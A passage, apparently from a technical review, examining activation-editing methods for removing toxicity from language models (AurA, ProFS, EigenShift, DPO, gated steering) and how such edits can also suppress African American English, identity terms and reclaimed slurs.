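With shares of 30% and 10%, $r$ is 0.2 and the loss is about 4%. Because $r$ is squared, even a partial rebalancing of the sets helps a lot. An edit that subtracts $v$ benefits less from rebalancing, because it removes a fraction $r$ of the dialect component, which is 50% in the first case and 20% in the second. It also shifts White-aligned English by the same amount.

The formula assumes that the labels are correct, that the sets differ only in toxicity and dialect, and that the two effects simply add up. It also measures activations from the average harmless text in White-aligned English. Real data will break some of these assumptions, and the loss can change considerably:

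- If the dialect direction is twice as long as the toxicity direction, the 20% loss becomes 50%.
- If a fifth of the toxic set is harmless text that raters mislabeled, the toxicity part of $v$ shrinks to $0.8t$ and the loss rises to 28%.
- If the two directions already overlap, with a cosine of $c$ between them, perfectly balanced sets still leave a loss of $c^2$.

Identity terms behave differently because they are rare. "Gay" was a strong clue to toxicity in Dixon and colleagues' data, but only 3% of the toxic comments contained it. That makes $r$ less than 0.03, so the formula gives a loss of under 0.1%. The difference of means depends on the gap in percentage points, which is small for a rare word, but a probe can give such a word a large weight if it reliably indicates toxicity.

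Cho and colleagues' results fit this at least loosely. They looked up which words in GPT-2's vocabulary lay closest to each probe direction they had trained. For the general toxicity probe, the closest words were all swear words and insults. For a separate "identity-hate" probe, which had only 1,405 positive examples, the closest words included "gays", "homosexuals" and "Jews", none of which is a slur. After they added a penalty that pushed the probes for different kinds of toxicity apart, the closest words to the identity-hate probe became "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT".

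This is direct evidence that a search for hostility can find the group's name. It also matters for the edit, because Cho and colleagues subtract the vector just before the model scores the next word, which makes words close to the vector less likely. They measured fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which hardly changed, but did not test whether the model could still write normally about gay people. No known study has measured how much a toxicity direction overlaps with AAE in a real model, so contamination by dialect is still only a calculation.

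### Tracing toxicity to a layer

A direction can exist at many layers, and an engineer still has to decide where to edit. In most language models each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, using several units called heads that work in parallel. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Causal tracing tries to find which of these parts carries the information behind a particular output, and it needs three runs of the same prompt:

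1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as written, and the researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher scrambles the representations of some words, which usually makes the original output less likely.
3. In the restored run, the words stay scrambled, but the researcher puts back the clean activations at one place in the model.

If the original output becomes likely again, that place carried information that mattered to that output. The indirect effect is the gain in probability over the corrupted run, and researchers average it over many prompts.

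The method comes from research on facts, where the words to scramble are the subject of the fact, such as "the Space Needle" in a prompt about its location. A toxic continuation has no such subject, so Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, split each prompt into phrases and scrambled the one that Perspective API scored as most toxic. They used 1,298 prompts that looked fairly innocuous but led GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, to toxic continuations. The average indirect effect was highest in the first six layers. Using Perspective also brings its biases into the search. In a prompt written in AAE, the method could scramble dialect words just because the classifier overrates their toxicity.

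Das and colleagues then edited the MLP weights so that the selected phrase would lead to a canned polite reply. They did this both at the layers tracing picked out and at randomly chosen layers.

| Edited layers | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One random layer | 47.5% | 88.1 |
| One traced layer | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |
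| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |

Editing random layers worked much better than editing the layers that tracing identified, at almost the same perplexity. Similar studies of facts had already found that the best place to change information may not be where tracing finds it. Restoring a layer shows that the information passing through it is enough to bring back the toxic word, but an edit elsewhere can still override that word later.

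Tracing still had some benefit. The random edits sometimes produced degenerate text, and GPT-3.5 rated the continuations after traced edits as more coherent. When Das and colleagues lowered the probability of the toxic word instead of teaching a replacement, editing the traced layers gave 22.3% toxic continuations with a perplexity of 102.4, compared with 19.4% and 125.9 for random early layers. The comparison used only about 100 prompts. All the perplexities also come from prompts chosen because they provoke toxicity, so they are weak evidence of the effect on harmless text.

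### Location and topic

Tracing can also pick out parts of a model that respond to a conversation's topic rather than its toxicity. Political prompts may draw more toxic replies than prompts about gardening, and a part of the model that responds to politics will then seem to be involved in toxicity. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) tried to correct for this in two small models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini.

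The researchers grouped prompts into three topics by similarity and had GPT-4 label the models' replies as toxic or not. For each MLP, they estimated how much of the prompt's effect on toxicity passed through it. They then repeated the estimate after weighting the prompts so that topic no longer predicted which prompt the model had received. This weighting was meant to imitate an experiment in which topic is assigned at random.

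After adjustment for topic, the MLPs' contributions were more even, especially in Bloomz, so some of the apparent concentration of toxicity in a few layers had come from topic. This evidence is modest, and Fotouhi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. Only 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic, and the three topics had similar rates (6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz). The researchers also left it to later work to switch off the MLPs they had identified and see whether toxicity fell. The same method could adjust for dialect instead of topic, which would test more directly what an edit might damage.

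More recently, Beniwal and Singh (2026) did report localization in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*. They compared activations on toxic and neutral prompts in five models and found toxicity disproportionately in early MLP layers, with differences between architectures. Scaling down the selected parts or making small weight edits there reduced toxicity consistently across 90 configurations. This test was much broader than Das and colleagues', which used a single model. But a drop in toxicity after an edit doesn't show that the edited parts are specific to toxicity, since random layers also worked in GPT2-XL. Fotouhi and colleagues' objection also applies unless the toxic and neutral prompts match in topic and dialect.

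Researchers disagree about which layers of a model encode toxicity most strongly. Waldis and colleagues found that lower layers did, while earlier work had placed it in upper layers. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found the stronger signal in the upper layers of models with 7–8 billion parameters.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each team summarized a text. Waldis and colleagues averaged activations over all its tokens. In an early layer, that average still reflects which words are present, so a probe can detect a slur even if the model has not yet encoded how the writer used it. Atil and colleagues used only the last token, which receives information about earlier words through attention. If this explanation is right, some of the "toxicity" found in early layers is little more than the presence of particular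 words, and an edit there would be especially likely to affect reclaimed slurs and plain identity terms.

### Is toxicity one direction?

The difference of means always returns a single direction, even if the model represents toxicity in a more complicated way. To check whether it does, Atil and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the probes' directions. Most pairs from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. At 0.5, projecting out one direction removes only a quarter of the other's squared length. They concluded that toxicity "rotates" as text passes through the model. Some of this apparent rotation could come from how the probes were fitted, since two probes with quite different weights can classify the same texts equally well.

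However, the edits also suggest that toxicity is spread across the model. Atil and colleagues trained the model further so that its activations on toxic text became perpendicular to the probe direction at each chosen layer. Changing one or two layers did very little, while changing three or more reduced toxicity further on average. The weights of the probe they examined were also spread over many dimensions, and no small set of neurons dominated. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes from four models that weakened toxic neurons only partly explain how DPO, a common form of preference training, reduces toxicity.

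Toxicity also varies by type. Cho and colleagues found similar directions for insults and obscenity (0.76) but not for obscenity and threats (0.18), with an average similarity of 0.36 across all pairs. Waldis and colleagues note that threats depend on context, whereas sexually explicit language depends mostly on individual words. A single direction trained on a mixed dataset will mainly reflect the common types. Jigsaw's dataset includes 8,449 obscene comments and only 478 threats, so an edit based on it could remove a lot of swearing between friends but miss many threats.

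Sometimes the search fails. Yu and colleagues tried to find several toxicity directions using ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 toxic and benign statements about minority groups, but couldn't find one that worked. After they projected out the difference of means, the model no longer refused outright but still didn't produce toxic text, so the direction apparently had more to do with refusal than with toxicity. A second direction, taken from the difference between two models, made the output unintelligible. The same team found directions for true and false statements that worked almost perfectly in several models, so the general approach was sound.

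ToxiGen's benign statements also mention minority groups, so identity terms are less useful for telling toxic statements from benign ones, which may have made the search harder. But this was a side experiment in an appendix, and other researchers have successfully steered models with ToxiGen by changing many attention heads at once.

### Matched pairs

One remedy is to pair every toxic text with a non-toxic one that is otherwise as similar as possible. The average difference within pairs still equals the difference between the two sets' means, but pairing helps because it balances the sets. If both versions of a sentence are in AAE, the dialect component cancels, and both $r$ and the loss in the worked example become zero.

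Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built ParaTox, a dataset of such pairs, in *CausalDetox*. They took 6,514 statements from ToxiGen and 14,200 from a collection of implicit hate speech, and asked the language model Vicuna-13B to write a toxic and a non-toxic version of each. Two Llama models had often refused to write the toxic versions. The prompt for the non-toxic version asked for a paraphrase that was "polite and completely non-toxic".

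That wording could reintroduce a dialect difference between the toxic and polite versions, because a model asked to be polite may also "correct" AAE into standard English. Suppose 60% of the toxic versions are in AAE and none of the polite ones are. Then $r$ is 0.6 and the loss is 26%, worse than the 20% from the unmatched sets. This may not happen in ParaTox, because Vicuna wrote both versions and may have put neither in AAE. But Wang and colleagues describe checks for blank, irrelevant or nonsensical answers, not for dialect, and they warn that Vicuna's biases could carry over. Someone building a better set could discard any pair whose two versions differ in dialect.

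CausalDetox also tries to choose the right attention heads. It first compresses the heads' activations into 32 numbers that represent whatever the heads have in common, such as topic or style. It then fits a model that predicts toxicity from one head's output together with those numbers, so that the head's score reflects less of any shared influence. The score estimates how far that head is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. The shared influences might include dialect, though nobody has checked, and they could include toxicity itself. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully identified the causes.

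The choice of heads affected the results. When Wang and colleagues steered 36 heads selected by their own method, Llama 3 8B's average toxicity on ToxiGen prompts fell from 0.250 to 0.183, and perplexity stayed at 13.0. When they chose heads by probe accuracy instead, toxicity fell to 0.208 and perplexity rose to 19.4. In a variant that adapts the direction to each prompt, steering the selected heads cut toxicity by 30.9%, compared with only 2.1% for random heads.

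This is a better result for localization than Das and colleagues got, though for heads instead of MLP layers. Switching off the selected heads without steering also reduced toxicity, by 16.4%. The edit lowered accuracy on school-level mathematics problems from 51.4% to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues mention the risk of censoring marginalized voices, but their tests don't include harmless dialect or reclaimed slurs.

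### More toxic text in training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose a different remedy, which is to train the model on more toxic text before any editing so that it develops a clearer concept of toxicity. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

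The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. Without steering, the version with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts. With weak steering, the 10% version scored 16.3 and the clean version 36.3, and they predicted general text almost equally well (a loss of 2.65 against 2.63). The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%.

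These are large differences, but Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the toy model. In Olmo they relied on probes, whose average accuracy rose by about one percentage point with 25% 4chan text. The improvement in steering is therefore better established than the explanation for it. They measured general damage by how well the model predicted ordinary web text, which wouldn't reveal much about AAE.

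The choice of toxic text could greatly affect what else is suppressed along with toxicity. The posts come from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where a group's name is likely to appear alongside hostility. Training on them might separate toxicity from most topics while tying it more closely to "gay" or "Muslim". More toxic text also may not help with AAE, which is rare in most training data too. If rare features tend to be entangled, as the toy experiment suggests, a model may need more harmless AAE before anyone can remove toxicity without disturbing the dialect.

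## Edits that apply to every input

The simplest way to edit out toxicity is to permanently weaken the neurons or directions that seem to carry it. This affects everything the model reads and writes, including nontoxic text. AurA weakens individual neurons, ProFS weakens directions in the output of whole layers, and EigenShift applies the edit at the last step, where the model turns activations into word probabilities. Preference training also changes the weights for every input, but it spreads the change across the network.

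### Turning neurons down

AurA uses each neuron as a small toxicity classifier. Suau and colleagues ran their 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences through a model and recorded each neuron's highest value in each sentence. A neuron's AUROC is then the probability that it reacts more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random non-toxic one. If the AUROC is above 0.5, AurA multiplies the neuron's output by

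$$\alpha = 2\,(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its output, and a perfect detector would keep none. The formula has no settings to tune and applies to the MLP layers but not to attention.

To measure the effect, Suau and colleagues had models continue 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard benchmark, 25 times each. For Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 38.0% to 17.3%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia rose only from 6.24 to 6.96, and its average score on common-sense questions stayed at 57.2%. Some other models degraded more. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 5.98 to 7.96, and Falcon-7B's score on trivia questions fell from 38.2% to 22.7%, partly because its answers became wordier and no longer matched the expected answer exactly.

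Human annotators compared continuations from seven models with and without AurA. On average, they found the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, but also less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Mistral-7B, the coherence figures were 39% and 10%, so readers can notice a difference even when perplexity rises by only 0.72.

The human ratings also matter because the automatic ones are partly circular. Jigsaw comments were used both to train the classifier that counted toxic continuations and to choose which neurons to dampen. If Jigsaw's labels overrate the toxicity of African American English (AAE), a model will score as less toxic just by writing less AAE.

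The choice of neurons mattered. When Suau and colleagues dampened random neurons in another model, MPT-7B, perplexity rose and toxicity hardly changed. But a high AUROC only shows that a neuron's activity correlates with the toxic label, and dialect alone can produce that correlation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron switches on for every sentence in AAE and stays at zero otherwise, and that 60% of the toxic sentences and 10% of the non-toxic ones are in AAE. Take a random sentence from each set. The toxic one gets the higher value if it is in AAE and the other isn't, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The two tie if both or neither are in AAE, with probability 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42, and a tie counts as half. So

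$$\text{AUROC}=0.54+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.42)=0.75,$$

and AurA halves the neuron's output. Yet the neuron reacts in exactly the same way to a threat in AAE and a birthday greeting in AAE. It carries no information about toxicity beyond dialect.

If the two shares of AAE differ by $r$, the AUROC is $(1+r)/2$ and the neuron loses a fraction $r$ of its output. Subtracting a contaminated direction would remove the same fraction of the dialect component. Projecting the direction out would remove less, and partly rebalancing the sentences would help more. The effect on rare words is again small. With the word frequencies in Dixon and colleagues' data, a neuron that responded only to "gay" would lose less than 3% of its output.

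The shares of AAE in this example are invented. Real neurons usually respond to several things at once, so weakening a neuron for one of its functions also weakens the others. *SGM* (2025), which applies the same kind of proportional damping to models that process images as well as text, describes benign activations as unaffected. This is true of the neurons that the method doesn't select, but harmless text can still pass through the ones it weakens.

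AurA appears to strongly affect text that activates those neurons. It roughly doubled Mistral-7B's perplexity on Jigsaw comments labeled as identity hate, from 150 to 299. Suau and colleagues count this as a success because the model is less likely to write such comments, but it is also worse at predicting them when someone else wrote them, for instance when a moderator pastes one in and asks for advice. The paper compares these comments only with Wikipedia text, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from the hostility and how much from the names of the groups.

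### Putting a price on side effects

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, try to account for neurons with several functions. They estimate two numbers for each neuron $j$. The first, $g_j$, measures how much turning the neuron up would help with the target behavior, such as avoiding toxic words. The second, $F_j$, measures how much changing the neuron would disturb the model's predictions on general-purpose text. The change to the neuron is then proportional to

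$$\frac{g_j}{F_j+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that helps a lot and disturbs little gets a large change, up to a fixed limit. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share of prompts that led to toxic output fell from 19.17% to 1.00%, with no loss in average score on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

This is a more sensible way to choose an edit's strength than AUROC alone, but the penalty for a side effect depends on the reference text. If a neuron never activates on that text, its $F_j$ is zero. If the reference text contains hardly any AAE, a neuron that matters mainly for AAE could therefore seem almost harmless to change, and CANS might change it *more* than a neuron that also matters for standard English. The remedy would be to include AAE, harmless identity mentions and reclaimed slurs in the reference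 text, which would increase the penalty for disrupting them.

### Removing directions from the weights

ProFS edits directions instead of neurons. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, started with 500 pairs of texts. The non-toxic member of each pair came from Wikipedia, and the toxic one came from PPLM, the method that Xu and colleagues had tested for detoxification, here running in the opposite direction. The edit then has four steps, which ProFS repeats at each layer from the middle of the model upwards:

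1. For each pair $i$, subtract the non-toxic text's activations from the toxic text's, giving a difference $t_i$.
2. Average the activations of the non-toxic texts, and remove from every $t_i$ the part that lies along this average. This is the centering step.
3. Find the $k$ directions that capture most of what remains. The first is the direction $v$ of length 1 that makes $\sum_i (v\cdot t_i)^2$ as large as possible, the second does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The standard technique for this is singular value decomposition (SVD).
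4. Project these directions out of the weights $W$ with which the MLP writes its output:

$$W'=\Big(I-\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_jv_j^{\top}\Big)W.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. After the edit, the MLP can no longer write along the $k$ directions on any input, though attention still can.

Removing two directions from GPT-2 Medium lowered the toxicity of its continuations from 48.0 to 26.8 out of 100 on prompts chosen to provoke it, and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO, trained on 2,000 preference pairs, lowered toxicity to 36.4 and raised perplexity to 29.9. When Uppaal and colleagues removed ten directions from Mistral-7B, its average score on seven general tests fell from 64.2 to 63.6.

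Centering was essential. Without it, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense. The average activation lies close to very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Toxic and non-toxic texts both have a large component in this direction, but in slightly different amounts, so the direction shows up in the differences between them and an uncentered edit deletes it. Centering protects what is typical of the non-toxic set, here Wikipedia, but not features that are common in AAE and rare in Wikipedia.

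Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in up to half of the pairs. This badly affected DPO but made almost no difference to ProFS, because swapping the labels of a pair turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$, which leaves the squared term $(v\cdot t_i)^2$ in step 3 unchanged.

This might sound like good news for dialect, since biased labels are wrong labels. But the experiment swapped labels at random *within* pairs, whereas a biased dataset contains pairs whose members differ in something besides toxicity. The square doesn't remove that extra difference, and it can make matters worse. Suppose, as in the example of a contaminated direction, that toxicity adds $t$ to a text's activations and AAE adds $d$. In 40% of the pairs, one member is in AAE and the other isn't, and the AAE member is the toxic one exactly half the time. In a difference of means, dialect cancels. In ProFS,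 the average of the squares is

$$(v\cdot t)^2+0.4\,(v\cdot d)^2,$$

so the first direction is toxicity and the second is dialect. Removing two directions then deletes the dialect direction *completely* from the output of the edited MLP layers, unless some other difference between the pairs is larger. Balancing the two sets as a whole doesn't help. Both members of each pair have to be in the same dialect.

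Texts adapted from Wikipedia probably contain little AAE, but their toxic versions differ from the originals in other ways. In one pair, a television advertisement features Donald Trump's son in the original and Snoop Dogg in the toxic version. More importantly, the words closest to the second direction in GPT-2 include "really" and "kinda" along with "damn" and "stupid". "Kinda" is only informal, though Uppaal and colleagues interpret the direction as toxic. Its presence is fairly direct evidence that the edit removes some casual language together with the insults.

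*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that any bias in the classifier behind the toxic examples will carry over into ProFS. That is right, but the problem is unusually easy to fix in ProFS, which reduced toxicity substantially with as few as 50 pairs. A few AAE speakers could write 50 pairs by hand, some with both members in AAE, and check that each pair differs only in toxicity.

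### Editing only the output

AurA chooses its neurons by how they react to sentences the model *reads*. This is the target of Shaik's objection that such methods confuse detecting toxicity with producing it. Shaik's own method, EigenShift, therefore leaves all the earlier layers alone and edits only the output layer, a matrix $W$ that converts the final activations $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. SVD splits the matrix into three parts,

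$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

Each column $v_i$ of $V$ is a direction in the final activations. The matching entry $\sigma_i$ of $\Sigma$ sets how strongly that direction affects the scores, and the matching column of $U$ determines which tokens it favors.

To find the directions that lead to toxic words, Shaik had the model continue prompts and used a classifier to mark the toxic tokens. For each direction, the method compares the activations just before toxic tokens with those just before other tokens:

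$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{\text{toxic}}[v_i\cdot h]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{non-toxic}}[v_i\cdot h].$$

It then multiplies $\sigma_i$ by a factor below 1 for the directions with the largest $\Delta_i$. The results for Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 directions, depend heavily on how many directions change and by how much.

| Directions changed | Multiplied by | Toxic output | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
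| None | – | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 9.28% | 6.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 9.42% | 6.24 |
| 410 | 0 | 9.21% | 6.75 |
| 1,024 | 0.9 | 8.97% | 6.23 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 7.27% | 6.76 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 4.71% | 9.84 |

Shaik's main result, in the last row, is a 58% drop in toxicity. That edit deleted a quarter of all the directions in the output layer, which is hard to describe as targeted, and it also raised perplexity by 58%. The largest reduction with no change in perplexity was 19%. Even that may be an overestimate, because shrinking five directions by a tenth appeared to cut toxicity by 17%, and such a small edit should have done almost nothing. Part of the drop in every row may come from chance or from a difference in how Shaik measured the baseline.

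Other models gave better results. In MPT-7B, toxic output fell from 11.13% to 2.33% while perplexity rose only from 6.80 to 6.90. The comparison with AurA is less certain because Shaik's own version of AurA raised Llama 2's perplexity to 19.3, while Suau and colleagues reported 7.96.

The distinction between detecting and producing is still useful, whatever the merits of EigenShift, because it separates two ways in which an edit can harm people who use AAE. Someone who writes "he be working" needs the model to understand that the man works regularly. That understanding builds up in the earlier layers, so AurA and ProFS can damage it, and the user may get a wrong answer in perfect standard English. EigenShift can't damage it in the same way. For any given text, the activations that reach the output layer are exactly what they were before. (This assumes that the model doesn't use the same matrix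 to read its input. GPT-2 does, so an engineer would have to edit a separate copy.)

Edits to later layers may generally raise perplexity less. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) found that strong interventions raised perplexity sharply, especially in the early and middle layers, while it stayed low with weak ones.

An output edit can still harm what the model writes. If words common in AAE share directions with slurs, the model will be less likely to use them in a story or a song lyric. The edit also suppresses reclaimed slurs, because the token is the same whoever is speaking. Higher perplexity could reflect either these problems or a loss of understanding, because perplexity is calculated from the output probabilities, which the edit changes. A model could understand an AAE sentence as well as it did before the edit and still have a higher perplexity on it.

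One of Shaik's examples shows the edit removing information from harmless text. The unedited model continued a prompt in the style of a news report by stating that a group of men had allegedly raped a girl. The edited model wrote that they "were allegedly involved in the assault" of a girl. Shaik presents this as safer wording that keeps the meaning, but "assault" leaves out what the men allegedly did. Reporting an alleged rape isn't rude or disrespectful, and a journalist or a survivor would have reason to object to the change.

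### Preference training spreads the change

Preference training with DPO doesn't look for toxic neurons or directions at all. For each prompt $x$, it needs a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, and it adjusts all the weights to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may move from $\pi_0$. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to its value under $\pi_0$.

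An earlier explanation was that DPO reduces toxicity by dampening a small number of toxic neurons, which would make DPO a kind of automatic AurA. Yang and colleagues tested this in four models they had trained on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their activations after DPO, changing nothing else. If those neurons were responsible, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does with DPO. It fell by 24% of that amount in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

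The rest came from small shifts almost everywhere. The neurons' output weights were nearly identical before and after training, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, with a small net shift away. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity pointed in the toxic direction and became less active. Others pointed the opposite way and became more active, and a search for toxic neurons would miss them.

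Yang and colleagues then imitated this pattern without training, by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. In Mistral-7B, average toxicity fell from 0.507 to 0.125, compared with 0.191 for DPO, and perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed. A measure of how closely the model reproduced Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.221 to 0.202.

### Is a distributed change safer for harmless text?

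It might seem so, because no single neuron loses much. A neuron that AurA would halve might change by only 1% under a distributed edit. But harmless text passes through all the neurons, so what matters is the sum of the changes. If neuron $i$ changes a layer's output by $\delta_i$, the effect on a dialect direction $f$ is

$$f\cdot\sum_i\delta_i.$$

Tiny changes to a model largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions. The changes in a toxicity edit can't all cancel, because together they have to move the model away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction overlaps with dialect, thousands of tiny changes along it do as much damage as one large change of the same total size.

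The results on ordinary text don't clearly favor distributed changes either. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, DPO roughly doubled Llama 3.1's perplexity on Wikipedia text but barely affected GPT-2's. Wikipedia was the only ordinary text they tested, so the experiment doesn't show the effects on AAE or reclaimed slurs.

The closest evidence on dialect comes from preference training for general helpfulness. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers wrote pairs of replies with the same content, one in standard English and one in the user's variety, and checked which reply each stage had made more likely. In nine of the ten families, DPO favored the AAE reply less for a user who wrote in AAE than for one who wrote in standard English. For OLMo 2 7B, the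 difference was 0.018 per token on a logarithmic scale, which adds up to a factor of about six over a 100-token reply.

After adjusting for how likely each reply was before DPO, Kou and colleagues found that DPO favored replies matching British and Australian spelling over replies matching AAE and Singlish in all ten model families. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in the two preference datasets they checked contained recognizable dialect. A distributed update can therefore treat dialects differently even when developers didn't target dialect and the data contain very little of it.

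This evidence concerns which dialect a model replies in, not whether it understands the user. The models rarely replied in AAE even before DPO, and some users may not want them to. OLMo 2 7B also kept the ability to do so after DPO. When Kou and colleagues asked it to answer in the user's variety, it used AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that DPO only thinly masks a model's capacity for toxic text. Preference training may change what a model does by default more than what it can do, which would make its side effects easier to reverse than those of an edit that deletes a direction.

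Alignment training may even improve a model's understanding of a dialect. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested whether models could work out what a speaker was describing in conversations in US, Indian and Nigerian English. Before training, the models were about equally poor at all three. For those based on Mistral, training improved results in all three but helped most with US English, which widened the gap between it and the other two. Much of that gap appeared during the fine-tuning before preference training. The study didn't test AAE.

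It is still unclear whether a distributed toxicity edit is safer, because no known study has applied AurA, ProFS and a toxicity-only DPO to the same model, adjusted them until they reduce toxicity equally, and compared the results on the same harmless AAE. Distributed edits are harder to repair, however. An engineer who finds that AurA has damaged the model's handling of AAE can look through the list of dampened neurons and restore the ones that respond to dialect. With ProFS, the engineer can drop a suspect direction. DPO provides no such list, so the main options are to undo the training or train again on better pairs.

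## Edits that switch on only when toxicity is detected

Most of the text a model processes has no toxicity to remove, so a gate switches the edit on only when the activations look toxic. If $v$ is a direction that leads away from toxicity and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, gated steering changes the activations $h$ to

$$h'=h+\alpha\,g(h)\,v.$$

The gate $g(h)$ is 0 when closed and 1 when open, though some gates also take values in between. A gate that is always open gives ordinary, unconditional steering.

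The gate that switches an edit on is in effect a toxicity classifier inside the model. If it classifies a harmless text correctly, the model processes that text exactly as it did before the edit, but if it misclassifies the text as toxic, the edit applies, often at full strength.

### Features chosen from a list of swear words

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, built gates from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. The entries in the list are called features. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into one value per feature, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from those values:

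$$f=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets low values to zero. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild $x$ accurately with most features at zero, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognizable thing. Each feature's direction is the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

To find the toxic features, Goyal and colleagues fed the SAE a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. They shortlisted the features that were active on the most tokens (or, in a second version, the most strongly active ones) and discarded any whose automatically generated description seemed irrelevant. This left three to eight features per layer. They then steered in three ways:

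- Constant steering subtracts a toxic feature's direction from every token.
- Per-input steering subtracts it from every token too, but only if at least one token activates the feature above a threshold, set at 10% of the feature's maximum.
- Per-token steering subtracts it only from the tokens that pass the threshold.

The edit subtracts the same amount from every token that passes the threshold, however strongly the token activated the feature. At a strength of 1, that amount equals the feature's maximum activation, so a token that barely passes loses about ten times as much of the direction as it contained.

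In GPT-2 Small, constant steering brought toxicity close to zero at high strengths, but almost all the output was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gated steering kept the text much more fluent and removed less toxicity, especially in the per-token form. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer small model from Google, the output stayed mostly fluent even with constant steering, so gating had little damage to prevent. Gated steering reduced toxicity nearly as much as constant steering did.

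Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate fluency in these tests, because perplexity is unreliable on prompts chosen to provoke toxicity. They also ran seven general benchmarks, but only with constant steering and with the features switched off entirely. Constant steering lowered scores by at most about 6%, for GPT-2 on a reading test. Gated steering would probably lower scores less, since ordinary benchmark questions rarely contain swear words.

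Per-input gates become less selective as texts get longer. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of opening the gate by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a text of $n$ harmless tokens opens it with probability $1-0.999^n$, which is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Real mistakes probably cluster in certain texts, which would lower these figures. But a long story with one swear word in its dialogue would still get the edit throughout.

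### CAST and DSAS

Researchers can also build a gate by comparing toxic text with harmless text. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST measures how closely a prompt's activations align with a "condition" direction. If the alignment passes a threshold, it adds a second direction to the model's activations at every later step of the response. Lee and colleagues used CAST to make models refuse harmful requests, which is also the aim of another gated edit, ToxEdit. Other researchers have since applied CAST to toxicity.

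To find the condition direction for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts and matched each with a randomly chosen harmless instruction. Because the matching was random, the two sets also differ in topic and wording. Their example of a harmful prompt is "Make fun of my Muslim classmate", and if groups such as Muslims come up more often in the harmful set, naming them could help switch on the edit.

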